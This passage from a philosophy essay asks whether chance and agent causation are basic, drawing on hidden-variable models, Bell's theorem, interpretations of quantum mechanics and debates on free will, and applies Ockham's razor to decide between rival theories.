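Lewis himself saw a difficulty with this answer. If a world contains only four patients, three of whom recover, and the best summary gives each a 0.75 chance of recovering, then there was a 0.32 probability that all four would recover. But if all four had recovered, the best summary would have said that the treatment always works, and the chance would have been 1. So the theory gives a probability of 0.32 to a history in which the 0.75 chance would not have existed. In a world with billions of patients the conflict is tiny, but it does not disappear.

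Ben avoids this problem because his basic chance stays at 0.75 whatever happens. But labelling a basic feature of the world "0.75" doesn't explain why anyone should be 75 percent confident of a recovery, a problem that resembles Lewis's complaint about "necessitation". Lewis can explain this fairly easily, since on his view the number comes from how often patients recover. Ben has to accept the link between chance and reasonable confidence as a further basic fact, or as part of what he means by "chance".

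### One number for a whole hospital

A determinist can reduce her million hidden numbers to one. She starts with a single number U for the first patient, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If U is below 0.75, the patient recovers, and she divides U by 0.75 to get the second patient's number. If U is 0.75 or more, the patient does not recover, and she subtracts 0.75 and divides the result by 0.25. The new number is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happened to the first patient. Repeating the rule therefore produces outcomes that look exactly like independent chances.

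Small differences in the starting number grow quickly. The series that start from 0.60 and 0.61 give the same outcomes for the first six patients, but the seventh recovers in only one of them. Predicting the thousandth patient's outcome would require knowing the starting number to hundreds of decimal places.

Systems like this are called chaotic. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (Murthy and Usha Devi, 2026) credits the French mathematician Henri Poincaré with recognizing that determinism does not guarantee predictability. He was studying three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Their exact state at one time fixes their later paths, but two almost identical starting states can lead to very different paths, and nobody can measure a starting state exactly.

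The philosopher Charlotte Werndl proved in 2009 that for every random process of the sort scientists use, there is a deterministic system that gives the same predictions about what we observe. A random-looking record is therefore poor evidence of chance. These deterministic systems include some that scientists already use, not just artificial ones like the rule for the hospital. Some of them also match a random process however finely we observe them, provided that our observations are not perfectly exact.

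Werndl later argued that indirect evidence can sometimes decide between a deterministic model and a random one that makes the same predictions. If a deterministic model of colliding balls follows from Newton's laws, all the evidence for those laws in other cases supports it, and the random model may have no such support. The determinist's rule for the hospital removes the need for 999,999 numbers, but it has no indirect support. Nothing in biology suggests that one patient's recovery fixes a number that decides what happens to the next, and nobody would have considered such a law for any other reason.

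### What would have happened without the drug

Hidden variables also commit a theory to facts about what would have happened if things had been different. Judea Pearl, whose methods for modelling causes are widely used in statistics and computer science, assumes that a deterministic model underlies every chancy causal model. The statistician Philip Dawid has objected for more than twenty years that we have no evidence for this.

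In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) illustrates the dispute with a patient who is not treated and does not recover. A deterministic model has to contain something that determines whether treatment would have cured her. Beckers allows a model's equations to have more than one solution, so that if treated she might or might not have recovered, and nothing determines which.

The pharmacist's drug shows how much the deterministic model adds. Three in four patients recover on the drug and one in four on salt water. If every outcome is fixed, there are four types of patient, and these are three of the mixtures that would give the pharmacist's figures:

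| Type of patient | First mixture | Second mixture | Third mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug | 50% | 75% | 56.25% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Recovers either way | 25% | 0% | 18.75% |
| Recovers neither way | 25% | 0% | 18.75% |

The mixtures differ in important ways. In the first, the drug never does any harm, but a third of the patients who take it and recover would have recovered anyway. In the second, it prevents one patient in four from recovering. No trial that compares treated and untreated patients could show which mixture is correct, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it on the same occasion. Pearl's assumption therefore requires facts much like those Cora believed in when she asked which wizard had done it. His position is better than hers only if researchers might one day identify the types by some other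 means, such as a blood test.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) argues that if the variables that sort patients into types are meant to stand for real features of patients, nothing guarantees that those features exist, and that if the variables are only a mathematical device, Pearl is treating a feature of his notation as a feature of the world. Dawid concludes that questions about what would have happened are meaningless in such cases, but Beckers thinks they can still be answered with probabilities. If a patient took the drug and recovered, the probability that she would not have recovered on salt water is 0.75, because that is how often salt water fails. The third mixture gives the same answer, and Beckers uses a mixture of this kind to calculate without supposing that patients really come in four types.

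Beckers also argues that chance can appear in a correct model of a deterministic world. In a simplified version of his argument, a switch has three indivisible positions, A, B and C, which make a lamp glow red, green and blue respectively. If a model records only whether the switch is at A, it leaves open whether the lamp will be green or blue when the switch is elsewhere. We cannot restore determinism by adding a variable that separates B from C, because Beckers requires every combination of values of a model's variables to describe a real situation. The new variable would therefore need two possible values even when the switch is at A, which would divide an indivisible position.

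Beckers rejects the reply that we should have recorded all three positions, because nobody has a general test for the right choice of variables that does not already assume what is in dispute. Still, his example helps Dawid less than it might seem to, because the switch and the lamp are deterministic. It shows that a model may need probabilities even when the world contains no basic chances. Beckers accepts this, and says that giving up Pearl's assumption does not mean giving up determinism about the world. In a companion paper, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), he deliberately removes causes from a model, so that its equations no longer settle what those causes had settled. The chance in these simplified models represents something the modeller left out.

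### Evidence that could separate the two

The simplest way to support a hidden cause is to find it. Suppose that doctors test twenty patients for the enzyme before treating them. Fifteen have it, and exactly those fifteen recover. If the enzyme determines who recovers, this outcome was certain given the test results. If each patient instead had an independent 0.75 chance of recovery, regardless of the enzyme, the probability of this outcome was (3/4)¹⁵ × (1/4)⁵, or about one in 77,000. In 1945 Jerzy Horzelski reported similar evidence about coins. When he used a mechanical device to keep the conditions of a toss nearly the same, the coin nearly always landed the same way.

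Failing to find a hidden cause is weaker evidence, since doctors may have looked in the wrong place. But if they have tested for every factor that their best theories suggest, and the treated patients' outcomes remain just as unpredictable, they can reasonably become more confident that no hidden cause exists.

A correlation between two effects can also be evidence. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes a chemical factory that succeeds in making its product in 80 percent of attempts. Whenever it makes the product it also makes a pollutant, and it never makes one without the other. If the factory had separate, independent chances of producing each, we would expect:

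- both in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of attempts
- only the product in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent
- only the pollutant in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent
- neither in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent

In fact, the factory produces both the product and the pollutant in 80 percent of attempts and neither in 20 percent. The factory is their common cause, but they remain dependent when we hold it fixed, unlike the barometer and the storm, which became independent when we held the pressure fixed.

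A believer in hidden variables can explain this by giving each attempt one U and having the factory produce both substances when U is below 0.8. Once we know U, we learn nothing more about the product from the pollutant. San Pedro and Suárez (2008) note in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism* that when two effects always occur together, any common cause that makes them independent must be deterministic. If the cause gives each effect a probability of p, independence requires them to occur together with probability p². But because they always occur together, that probability must also equal p, and p² = p only when p is 0 or 1.

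Someone who thinks that common causes must make their effects independent therefore has an argument for hidden causes. San Pedro and Suárez reject that requirement. They discuss Bas van Fraassen's example of an atom that emits two particles after a collision. The first particle leaves at one of two angles, each with a probability of one half, and the second always leaves at the matching angle, because momentum has to balance. Two independent chances would produce a match only half the time. But it seems possible that the collision did not determine the angles and that a single chance event fixed both.

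The factory's figures therefore count against the product and the pollutant each having a separate chance of being made, but not against chance playing a role. Ben could say that a certain reaction has an 80 percent chance of taking place and always makes both substances when it does. The reaction would then be a deterministic common cause of the product and the pollutant, even though the reaction itself occurs by chance. Cartwright's factory is hypothetical, so she can stipulate that it contains no such intermediate step, but a chemist with a real factory would look for one.

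How reasonable it is to expect a hidden detail depends on what else we know. Beckers describes a cue ball that can knock two other balls into opposite pockets. If we record only that there was a collision, learning that one ball went in makes it more likely that the other did too. If we also record the cue ball's exact momentum, learning about one ball no longer changes the probability for the other. We expect the momentum to matter because we have seen its effects in many other collisions, and adding a hidden variable that our theories already include does not violate the razor.

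### Schrödinger's photons

Quantum mechanics is the main reason to think that some chances don't come from hidden causes. The simplest examples involve a polarizer, a filter that lets through a fraction of the photons (particles of light) that reach it. The fraction is cos² φ, where φ is the angle between the photons' polarization and the filter's axis. At 30 degrees this is exactly 0.75, the same as the recovery rate of Ben's patients.

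In 1943 the British mathematician Edmund Whittaker argued that no hidden variable could explain this. If each photon carried one of two labels, "pass" or "fail", 75 percent would have to carry "pass" to give the right result at 30 degrees. But an experimenter can turn the filter to 60 degrees while the photons are on their way. Only 25 percent should then get through, and the labels cannot change to match the new angle. Whittaker also relied on a 1932 proof by John von Neumann, which most physicists took to show that hidden variables were impossible.

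Whittaker's argument set off a debate in the journal *Nature*. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, drafted a reply some time after 25 November 1944. *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026) publishes it for the first time. Schrödinger blamed the difficulty on Whittaker's assumption that there are only two labels. He instead gave each photon a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that determines whether it passes at every angle φ. The photon passes if x is at least sin² φ. At 30 degrees, photons with an x of 0.25 or more get through, which is 75 percent of them. At 60 degrees, the threshold rises to 0.75 and only 25 percent get through.

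This is the same construction as the patients' U, except that the other end of the range counts as success. Schrödinger also saw that he needed a rule for changing the photons' numbers, because the numbers of those that pass are no longer spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 30 degrees they all lie between 0.25 and 1. He supposed that a photon's number changes to (x − sin² φ)/cos² φ as it passes, which restores the even spread for a second filter. The hospital's rule for getting from one patient to the next does the same thing.

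Schrödinger concluded that evidence and logic together could never prove either determinism or indeterminism impossible. At most they could show that one of them is "extremely inconvenient, because it introduces unwarrantable hypotheses". His model was not a defence of determinism, which, as Del Santo shows, he had doubted since the early 1920s. In the manuscript he says that people got the idea of a law of nature from events that turned out to depend on statistics, and were then tempted to imagine exact laws underneath. He thought our picture of the world would be more unified if the exact laws proved unnecessary, which is an argument from economy in favour of chance.

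His claim about what proof can achieve seems right for a single photon. Whittaker had refuted a particular theory, and the refutation did not apply to a slightly richer one. But physicists saw much more clearly how inconvenient hidden variables are when they considered two photons at once.

### What Bell's theorem excludes

The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that experiments can test a large class of hidden-variable theories. In the usual test, a source sends pairs of photons to two distant laboratories. In one, Alice chooses between two filter angles and writes down +1 if her photon passes and −1 if it does not. Bob does the same in the other. For each of the four combinations of angles, they multiply their two results for each pair and average the products. The CHSH quantity (named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt) is the sum of three of these averages minus the fourth.

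Suppose that hidden variables fix every result in advance. Write a₀ and a₁ for the results Alice would get at her two angles and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. If neither person's result depends on the angle the other chooses, each pair of photons has a definite value for

a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So the total for each pair is always +2 or −2, and its average cannot exceed 2.

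Quantum mechanics allows the quantity to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. With suitably prepared photons, the average product for two filters is the cosine of twice the angle between them. If Alice uses 0 and 45 degrees and Bob uses 22.5 and −22.5 degrees, three of the averages are about 0.707 and the fourth is about −0.707. Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth gives about 4 × 0.707, or 2.83. Experiments have repeatedly found values above 2.

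The proof uses two assumptions besides the hidden variables. The first is locality, which means that neither Alice's result nor Bob's depends on what happens in the other's laboratory. The second is that the choice of angles is independent of the hidden variables. Otherwise, each combination of angles might select an unusual sample of photons, and the four averages would not describe the same population. A violation of the bound thus excludes local hidden variables with independent settings. It does not exclude hidden-variable theories in which a distant setting affects a result, or theories in which the settings and the photons are correlated from the start.

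The result does not favour chance over hidden causes either. Suppose Alice's photon has a chance of passing that depends on her angle and on something the photons share from the source, and Bob's photon has its own independent chance. As in the hospital example, we can then give each laboratory a hidden number and a threshold without changing the statistics. Each result now depends only on local factors, so the bound of 2 applies, and local chances of this kind fail in the same way as local hidden variables.

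Chance does allow a theory to break locality differently. Rutzinger (2026), in *Gisin's Argument and the Limits of Causal Explanations in Relativistic Spacetime*, divides locality into two conditions:

- **Parameter independence:** the probability of Alice's result does not depend on Bob's setting.
- **Outcome independence:** once we know the settings and the hidden variables, Bob's result tells us nothing more about Alice's.

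A deterministic theory always satisfies outcome independence, because once everything relevant is known, learning one result adds no information about the other. If its settings are independent, it has to violate parameter independence to match the experiments, so Bob's choice of filter setting makes a difference to what happens to Alice's photon. A chancy theory can violate outcome independence instead. The two results then resemble Cartwright's product and pollutant, which a single chancy event produced together, except that the laboratories may be many miles apart.

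We can still simulate such a theory with hidden numbers and preserve all the frequencies, but only by making a distant setting matter where it did not before. The simulation therefore loses a feature that many physicists value. Rutzinger reports that Sheldon Goldstein and his colleagues made a similar point against people who wanted to extend results about deterministic theories to theories that involve chance just by treating random numbers as hidden variables.

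Relativity makes the problem worse because observers who move differently can disagree about which of two distant measurements came first. The physicist Nicolas Gisin used this in a 2011 argument against deterministic theories. For some observers, Alice gets her result before Bob chooses his angle, so if the future cannot affect the past, her result does not depend on his choice. Other observers see the reverse order, so by the same reasoning Bob's result does not depend on Alice's choice. Since all of them describe the same two results, combining their descriptions gives a local theory, and local theories cannot exceed 2.

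A determinist has to let the future affect the past, deny that the settings are independent, or say that some observers are right about the order of events and others are wrong. The last option is perhaps the least strange, but relativity gives no way to tell who is right. Rutzinger extends Gisin's argument to chancy theories by also assuming that all observers agree about which events have a direct causal connection. A believer in chance can reject that assumption, so she has one more option than the determinist.

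### Why rival theories cite the same razor

Physicists describe the state of a quantum system with a wave function, which changes deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. Murthy and Usha Devi point out that small differences between two quantum states do not grow under this equation, so quantum randomness is not simply chaos in the wave function. The problem arises with measurement. When a photon meets a filter, the equation alone leads to a combination of "passed" and "blocked", but an experimenter sees only one of these.

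The Copenhagen interpretation, as Krizek (2017), in *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics*, describes it, says that the wave function is complete and that on measurement it collapses at random into a definite outcome. Three other approaches try to say what happens without giving measurement a special role:

| Theory | What it adds to the Schrödinger equation | What it says about the outcome |
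|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles with definite positions, and an equation that guides them | Fixed in advance by the positions, which we do not know exactly |
| Collapse theories | A law by which wave functions collapse at random | Settled by a basic chance |
| Many worlds | No further law and no particles | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the wave function |

Krizek collected passages in which physicists and philosophers appeal to the razor, and found that nearly every side in the debate over interpreting quantum mechanics uses it. Anton Zeilinger uses it to argue for the Copenhagen interpretation and against both Bohmian mechanics and many worlds. Hilary Greaves and Lev Vaidman use it to argue for many worlds. Oliver Passon denies that it counts against Bohmian mechanics, which adds an equation for the particles but removes the special rules about measurement.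 Gisin complained that many worlds violates the razor, and was told to apply the razor to the Schrödinger equation, not to the physical world.

These people mostly count different things. When Zeilinger asks why anyone should "invent so many worlds", he is counting individual worlds. Greaves replies that many worlds adds nothing "at the fundamental level", which is the level that matters under Schaffer's Laser. Passon counts laws and rules. Max Tegmark suggests counting the information needed to specify a theory, and says that a whole collection can need less than one of its members. For example, "all the whole numbers" is much shorter than the description of most numbers with a million digits.

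Krizek concludes that the razor does not apply to these interpretations, and that using it is a matter of taste until someone finds a way to measure simplicity. His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. His quotations show that people disagree about what to count, sometimes with arguments on each side, but some comparisons are straightforward once we specify what we are counting. Bohmian mechanics has more fundamental things than many worlds, for example, because it accepts the same wave function and adds particles. It is harder to decide how much this should matter when many worlds has its own difficulties, such as explaining why an outcome should have a probability of 0.75 if every outcome is certain to happen.

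Only collapse theories clearly treat chance as basic, so the success of quantum mechanics does not by itself prove that there are primitive chances. Collapse theories are also easier to test than Bohmian mechanics and many worlds, which aim to reproduce the standard predictions exactly, because they predict small departures from them. For example, a large enough object should not remain for long in a combination of two places. If experimenters found such a departure at the predicted rate, they would have strong evidence for the collapse law. A determinist could still assign a hidden number to every collapse, as Schrödinger did to every photon, but would then have to explain why these unobservable numbers depend on the settings of distant instruments when the law of chance needs no such dependence.

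## Agent causation as a test case

Some philosophers posit a causal primitive, agent causation, specifically to account for people's choices. They hold that when someone chooses freely, the person causes the choice, and that this doesn't consist in events inside the person causing it. Agent causation therefore connects a person with an event, whereas Cora's relation connected two events, the dose and the recovery.

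Things are uncontroversially causes in an everyday sense. Water dissolves sugar, and the sun burns people's skin. Clarke's *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency* shows how this kind of causation might be reduced to causation by events: a thing causes an effect if and only if some event involving the thing causes it. For example, the water dissolved the sugar by coming into contact with it. Believers in agent causation deny that any such formula captures what a person does in choosing freely. A person is a substance, meaning something that lasts through time and undergoes changes, and they hold that the causing of a choice by this substance cannot be reduced to anything more basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, substances cannot be effects, so the person is an "uncaused cause" of the choice.

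Most defenders of agent causation are libertarians about free will, who believe that people have free will and would lack it if determinism were true. They therefore hold that earlier events leave the choice open and that the person then settles it. But someone can accept agent causation without indeterminism. Pereboom's *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* cites Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin, who think that people can be basic causes even if earlier events determine what they will cause.

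### Whether events leave the person out

The philosopher Robert Kane describes a businesswoman who can either stop to help an assault victim or hurry on to work. Suppose her moral and self-interested reasons are equally strong, and she stops. Event-causal libertarians say that her concern for the victim caused her decision, although there was a 0.5 chance that her ambition would cause the opposite decision. This is indeterministic causation between events, so Ben can accept it without adding anything to his theory.

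Pereboom thinks this account gives her too little control to be responsible for what she does. Her reasons made the two decisions equally probable, so they did not settle which one she would make. If only events are causes, nothing else could have settled it either. He calls this the disappearing agent argument, because the woman seems to disappear just when the decision has to be settled. By "settling" he means determining, and making the difference as to, which action occurs. Agent causation would let her settle the decision, since she would be a cause in her own right.

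Mark Balaguer, an event-causal libertarian, replies that nothing is missing. Suppose God rewinds the universe and replays a choice like this a hundred times, and the person chooses each option about fifty times. In every replay it is still the person who chooses, consciously and on purpose, and Balaguer thinks we can't hope for more control than that when someone's reasons are evenly balanced. Clarke argues similarly in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"* that although nothing before the decision settled whether the woman would stop, she settled it by deciding. Event-causal libertarians can say this because they accept that people make decisions, and think that making a decision consists in certain events causing others.

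Pereboom answers that settling is an exercise of causal control, and that the only events that did the causing were reasons that left the matter open. Clarke agrees that the reasons did not settle the matter but denies that this means the woman didn't settle it. Her deciding can consist in her reasons causing an intention to stop, though the same reasons might not have caused it. Her deciding then settles something that her reasons alone did not. Pereboom could stipulate that only a basic cause can settle anything, but then his opponents can deny that free choice requires settling in his sense.

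Chatton and Ockham had a similar dispute about the fire. Pereboom thinks that the woman's reasons and what they cause are not enough to make "she settled it" true, so he looks for something more. Agent causation would be enough, just as Chatton's active heating was. But that does not show that her reasons and their effects are insufficient, and Clarke has given a reasonable account of how they could be enough.

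### Whether agent causation removes luck

Philosophers also appeal to agent causation because an undetermined choice can look like luck. There could be a second world, exactly like the businesswoman's until the moment of decision, in which she hurries on to work. Nothing about her before that moment explains the difference between the two worlds. If the difference is just luck, it is hard to see how she could deserve praise for stopping.

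Event-causal libertarians reply that in each world she acts on her own reasons, which raised the probability of what she did. Alfred Mele adds that over a lifetime, people influence how likely they are to act in particular ways. If she has often helped strangers, she may have made herself more likely to help this one. She could not have influenced her earliest choices this way, but Mele points out that we hold small children only slightly responsible for what they do.

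Agent causation does not clearly do better. Suppose the woman, as a basic cause, causes a decision to stop in one world and a decision to go to work in the other. As Clarke points out, the worlds still do not differ before she does this, so we can ask again whether the difference is luck. Pereboom thinks it isn't, because it consists in her using her power one way rather than the other. That reply is fair if using the power is already an exercise of control. But an event-causal libertarian can say that the difference consists in her deciding one way rather than the other, and that deciding is already an exercise of control. Both replies depend on the same sort of claim, and the extra primitive has not made it easier to defend.

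How much agent causation adds to a theory depends on how widely its defenders apply the idea of causation by substances. Some philosophers now believe that all causation is fundamentally of this kind. If they are right, a person causes a choice in the same way that water dissolves sugar, and agent causation requires no additional undefined concept. But electrons would also be basic causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an electron might be an undetermined cause of what it does. Electrons aren't responsible for anything, so control must require more than being a basic, undetermined cause. The difference may be that people act for purposes, but event-causal libertarians also believe that people do.

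If only people and perhaps animals are basic causes, agent causation sets them apart from other things, but it also adds a kind of causing that occurs nowhere else. Clarke thinks there would then be a strong presumption against this exception. The assumption is therefore most economical if other things are basic causes too, but that version does the least to explain control.

Whether agent causation is a necessary posit also depends on what it is meant to explain. Pereboom is open to the idea that agent causation would give people the control that moral responsibility requires, but he thinks the evidence is against it and concludes that we probably lack this kind of free will. Someone who agrees with him about what free will requires can therefore give up free will instead of accepting the posit. Peter van Inwagen argues that we have good moral reasons to believe in free will, because people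 are sometimes responsible for what they do and could not be without it. Others answer that we should suspend judgment about whether anyone is responsible until we have evidence for the indeterminism that free will supposedly requires. Ada, Ben and Cora all accepted the recoveries they were trying to explain, but there is no such agreement that people have free will in Pereboom's sense.

### A 32 percent chance

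Pereboom's evidence against agent causation comes from physics. Free choices lead to physical changes in the brain and body. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they fix those changes. It would then be an incredible coincidence if choices that the laws did not determine always agreed with the laws.

Pereboom thinks the problem returns under laws of chance, even though they seem to leave more room for free choice. Suppose each of a large class of possible actions has a physical component with a probability of about 0.32. Over many cases, we should expect the component to occur close to 32 percent of the time. But if people settle whether it occurs, and the law does not govern how they settle it, Pereboom sees no reason to expect them to choose it at that rate, and he calls a match "a wild coincidence".

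Suppose there are 10,000 opportunities for actions of this kind. If each has an independent 0.32 chance of producing the action, we should expect 3,200 actions, with a standard deviation of about 47, and the probability that the number falls between 3,100 and 3,300 is about 0.97. Suppose an agent-causal theory instead makes no prediction about the rate, so that every number from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely. The same range contains 201 of the 10,001 possible numbers, so its probability under this theory is about 0.02. A result in that range would therefore favor the law alone over this agent-causal theory by about 48 to one. Similar results for three independent classes of action would favor the law alone by more than 100,000 to one.

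If people instead performed 3,500 of the actions, the difference from 3,200 would be more than six times the usual variation. Physicists would have strong evidence that the law was incomplete. Agent causation could explain the difference, but so could an unknown physical cause.

This version of the posit can be tested, and nobody has found evidence for it. Ansgar Beckermann, writing in Herzberg and von Wachter's *Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action* (2019), says he would be impressed if someone sitting five meters from a bottle tried to knock it over by thought alone and succeeded in eight attempts out of ten, with careful checks revealing no trick. In the brain, one would have to show that a neuron released its chemical signals without a sufficient physical cause, and that the person caused it to do so. Beckermann knows of no evidence for this, and he doubts that the second part can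 be tested. Holding a possible cause fixed and varying everything else helps experimenters find out whether one event causes another, but they have no similar way to distinguish an event that a person causes from one that merely happens in the person's presence.

A defender of agent causation can avoid the mismatch by letting the law cover the person's contribution. Clarke worked out a theory of this kind, though he did not endorse it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the person's reasons cause a decision indeterministically, and the person causes it too. It is a law of nature that the decision occurs only if the person causes it. So if a decision has a 0.32 chance of occurring, there is the same chance that the person will cause it, and we should expect a rate of 32 percent. Agent causation concerns who settles the matter each time and does not change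 the rate we should expect from the law.

Another advantage of Clarke's theory is that it treats reasons as causes alongside the person, so it can explain their role in the same way as an event-causal libertarian does. Timothy O'Connor, a leading defender of agent causation, had proposed that only the person causes a free choice, so he had to explain how someone can choose *for* a reason that isn't a cause of the choice. His answer is that the person causes an intention to act in order to satisfy a certain desire. Critics reply that people often decide for many reasons at once, and that it is implausible that an intention refers to them all.

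*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023), another reply to Pereboom, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, concludes that his argument works for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. One might doubt the argument because if, every month, 32 percent of a café's customers order tea, nobody infers that the customers don't choose their drinks. Pereboom could answer that their tastes explain the café's figure, whereas a physical law gives 0.32 without reference to anyone's choices. But this is a difficulty only if a person's power to choose lies outside the laws. Clarke reads Pereboom as thinking that free will requires such a power, and says that nobody has given a good argument that it does.

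Clarke's theory therefore survives the coincidence objection, but the statistics can't support it, because an event-causal libertarian who gives the decision a chance of 0.32 makes the same predictions. Like Cora's relation, the agent's causing would make no difference to the statistics, so its defenders need some other kind of evidence.

### What acting feels like

O'Connor thinks that our experience provides this evidence. When he decides something for reasons, it ordinarily seems to him that "I produce my decision in view of those reasons", not that the reasons cause him to act. Terry Horgan similarly claims that when you raise your arm and clench your fist, you experience the movement as something you are doing yourself, not as something your wishes are causing. Martine Nida-Rümelin adds that we should be reluctant to accept a theory that implies our experience of ourselves is always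 fundamentally mistaken.

Clarke accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that people experience themselves as causing their actions. He points out that such an experience can fail to present mental events as causes of the action without denying that they are. Someone who watches water dissolve sugar doesn't see the molecules interact, but her experience isn't mistaken if they do. Similarly, if a person's causing an action consists in mental events causing it, an experience of causing the action is accurate. The experience would conflict with the event-causal theory only if it also presented the causing as basic, and it is hard to see how an experience could do that.

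The experience of acting favors agent causation only if rival theories make that experience less probable, yet supporters of those theories appeal to it too. The philosopher John Searle endorses an event-causal theory as the one that best captures what it is like to act. Carl Ginet, who thinks that free actions need no cause at all, says that they have an "actish" quality, meaning they feel as if one were directly making them happen, but he denies that people really are agent causes. He also admits that stimulating someone's brain could produce an event with this quality even if the person had no relevant desire or intention, so the feeling alone doesn't guarantee that the person is acting.

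Beckermann doubts that the experience is about causation. He agrees that people are aware of a difference between what they do and what happens to them, but he thinks this is an awareness of being active. His evidence includes operations in which the surgeon Penfield stimulated areas of patients' brains that control movement. The patients' limbs moved, but the patients experienced the movements as imposed on them. So people can sometimes tell their own actions from movements caused by something else. Every theory of action has to allow for this, and Beckermann does so by saying that in a normal action the brain's own control system produces the signals to the muscles.

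A more general objection to O'Connor is that we could hardly learn what the laws of nature are like from the feeling of choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this objection would also rule out sound inferences. A woman who feels herself falling can at least infer that the laws of nature allow people to fall. The experience of acting may likewise show that the laws allow people to act, but it doesn't show what acting consists in, which is what the theories disagree about.

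### Whether agents need gaps in the laws

Helen Steward defends a different kind of libertarianism in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation* (Beebee, 2014) explains that Steward's agents include goats as well as people, and have a kind of control over their parts that a washing machine lacks. Steward does not believe in souls, and she accepts that at any given time, two worlds could not differ in their facts about agents without differing physically. But she thinks agents could not control their bodies if earlier physical conditions made every movement inevitable.

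Steward also thinks that the laws limit what an agent can do without giving each possible action a definite probability. She draws on Nancy Cartwright's idea that physical laws strictly apply only in a narrow range of well-controlled situations. A goat may wander into an experiment, and in 2009 a bird dropped a piece of baguette into the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Steward sees no reason to assume that some law fixed the chance of such events in advance. If she is right, there may be no figure of 0.32 for people's choices to match, and Pereboom's objection does not arise.

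Beebee questions the step from control to indeterminism. Even if earlier events in Jane's brain made it inevitable that her hand would take a beer from the fridge, a description of her brain might not include every cause. Jane's wanting a beer may also be a cause, and perhaps Jane is too. Steward herself says something similar about a wall demolished by a car. The car is a cause, and so is the fact that something of a certain size hit the wall at a certain speed, and neither excludes the other. Beebee asks why an agent and the conditions in her brain can't both be causes in the same way.

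Steward compares agents' control over their parts to a whirlpool's influence on its water molecules, and thinks that both require gaps in the laws governing the parts. Beebee objects that a whirlpool in a remote place, undisturbed by animals, could presumably develop deterministically and still be a whirlpool. She also argues that even if agents do need gaps, ordinary probabilistic laws would provide them, since those laws don't make any particular movement inevitable. Steward therefore needs another argument to show that actions can't even have definite probabilities.

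These are good objections to Steward's claim that agency *requires* such open laws, but they don't show that the actual laws are complete. Beebee concedes that if belief in complete laws is only an article of faith, it is unfair to demand as much from Steward as we would from a skeptic who challenged a belief we had good reason to hold. Someone applying the razor might even welcome Steward's position, because a law that covers every movement of every goat is also something we should posit only if we need it. Leaving out that law makes the theory simpler, but it doesn't give us a reason to put a basic power in its place.

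Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) have since defended indeterminism more broadly. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, they argue that the universe is not deterministic at any scale, relying partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum. They propose "pervasive indefiniteness", the view that the present state of a complex system such as a person always leaves many futures physically possible. They reject the common picture of a brain that runs deterministically except when a quantum event occasionally disturbs it.

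Their physical argument is less decisive than they suggest, because observations that agree with standard quantum mechanics cannot refute Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic. But if the universe is not deterministic, libertarians no longer have to worry about determinism, or about the indeterminism in the brain being too rare or in the wrong place to affect choices. That would remove an obstacle for Kane and Balaguer as much as for O'Connor.

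Potter and colleagues say that the important question would then be where control comes from, that is, how a person brings about the future she chose when many are physically possible. O'Connor can answer that the person has a basic power to bring it about. An event-causal libertarian can answer that her reasons bring it about, through the brain processes that carry out her decisions. An open future is compatible with both answers and makes neither more probable.

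## What the razor can settle when theories are otherwise level

O'Connor and an event-causal libertarian can predict the same choices, just as Ben and Cora predict the same recoveries. When evidence cannot decide between two theories, philosophers often choose the simpler one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers believe that simpler theories are better, "other things being equal". Anyone who prefers a theory on this basis has to show that the two theories are otherwise equal.

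### What has to be equal

Even when two theories agree about every observation, one may explain more than the other, or fit better with the rest of science or with what people find obvious. Ben and a reductionist about laws both expect released stones to fall, but Ben thinks that only a basic law explains why they do. If he is right, the two theories are not otherwise equal, so simplicity cannot serve as a tie-breaker. The reductionist has to show that her summary explains as much as his law, or that the extra explanation does not justify assuming a basic law.

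de Melo (2024), in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice*, points out that creationists posit fewer entities than evolutionary biologists, because they need no intermediate species. He concludes that a simpler theory can be false. The example also shows why the condition matters, since the intermediate species explain fossils and shared anatomy that a creationist has to explain in some other way.

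Fit with science can limit what the razor removes. The philosophers Esfeld and Deckert defend "Super-Humeanism", the view that the natural world consists only of particles and the distances between them. *Ultimate-Humeanism* (Andrews 2024) reports their argument that this is the most parsimonious ontology *compatible with our best physical theories*. Without that restriction, an ontology with a single particle would be more parsimonious.

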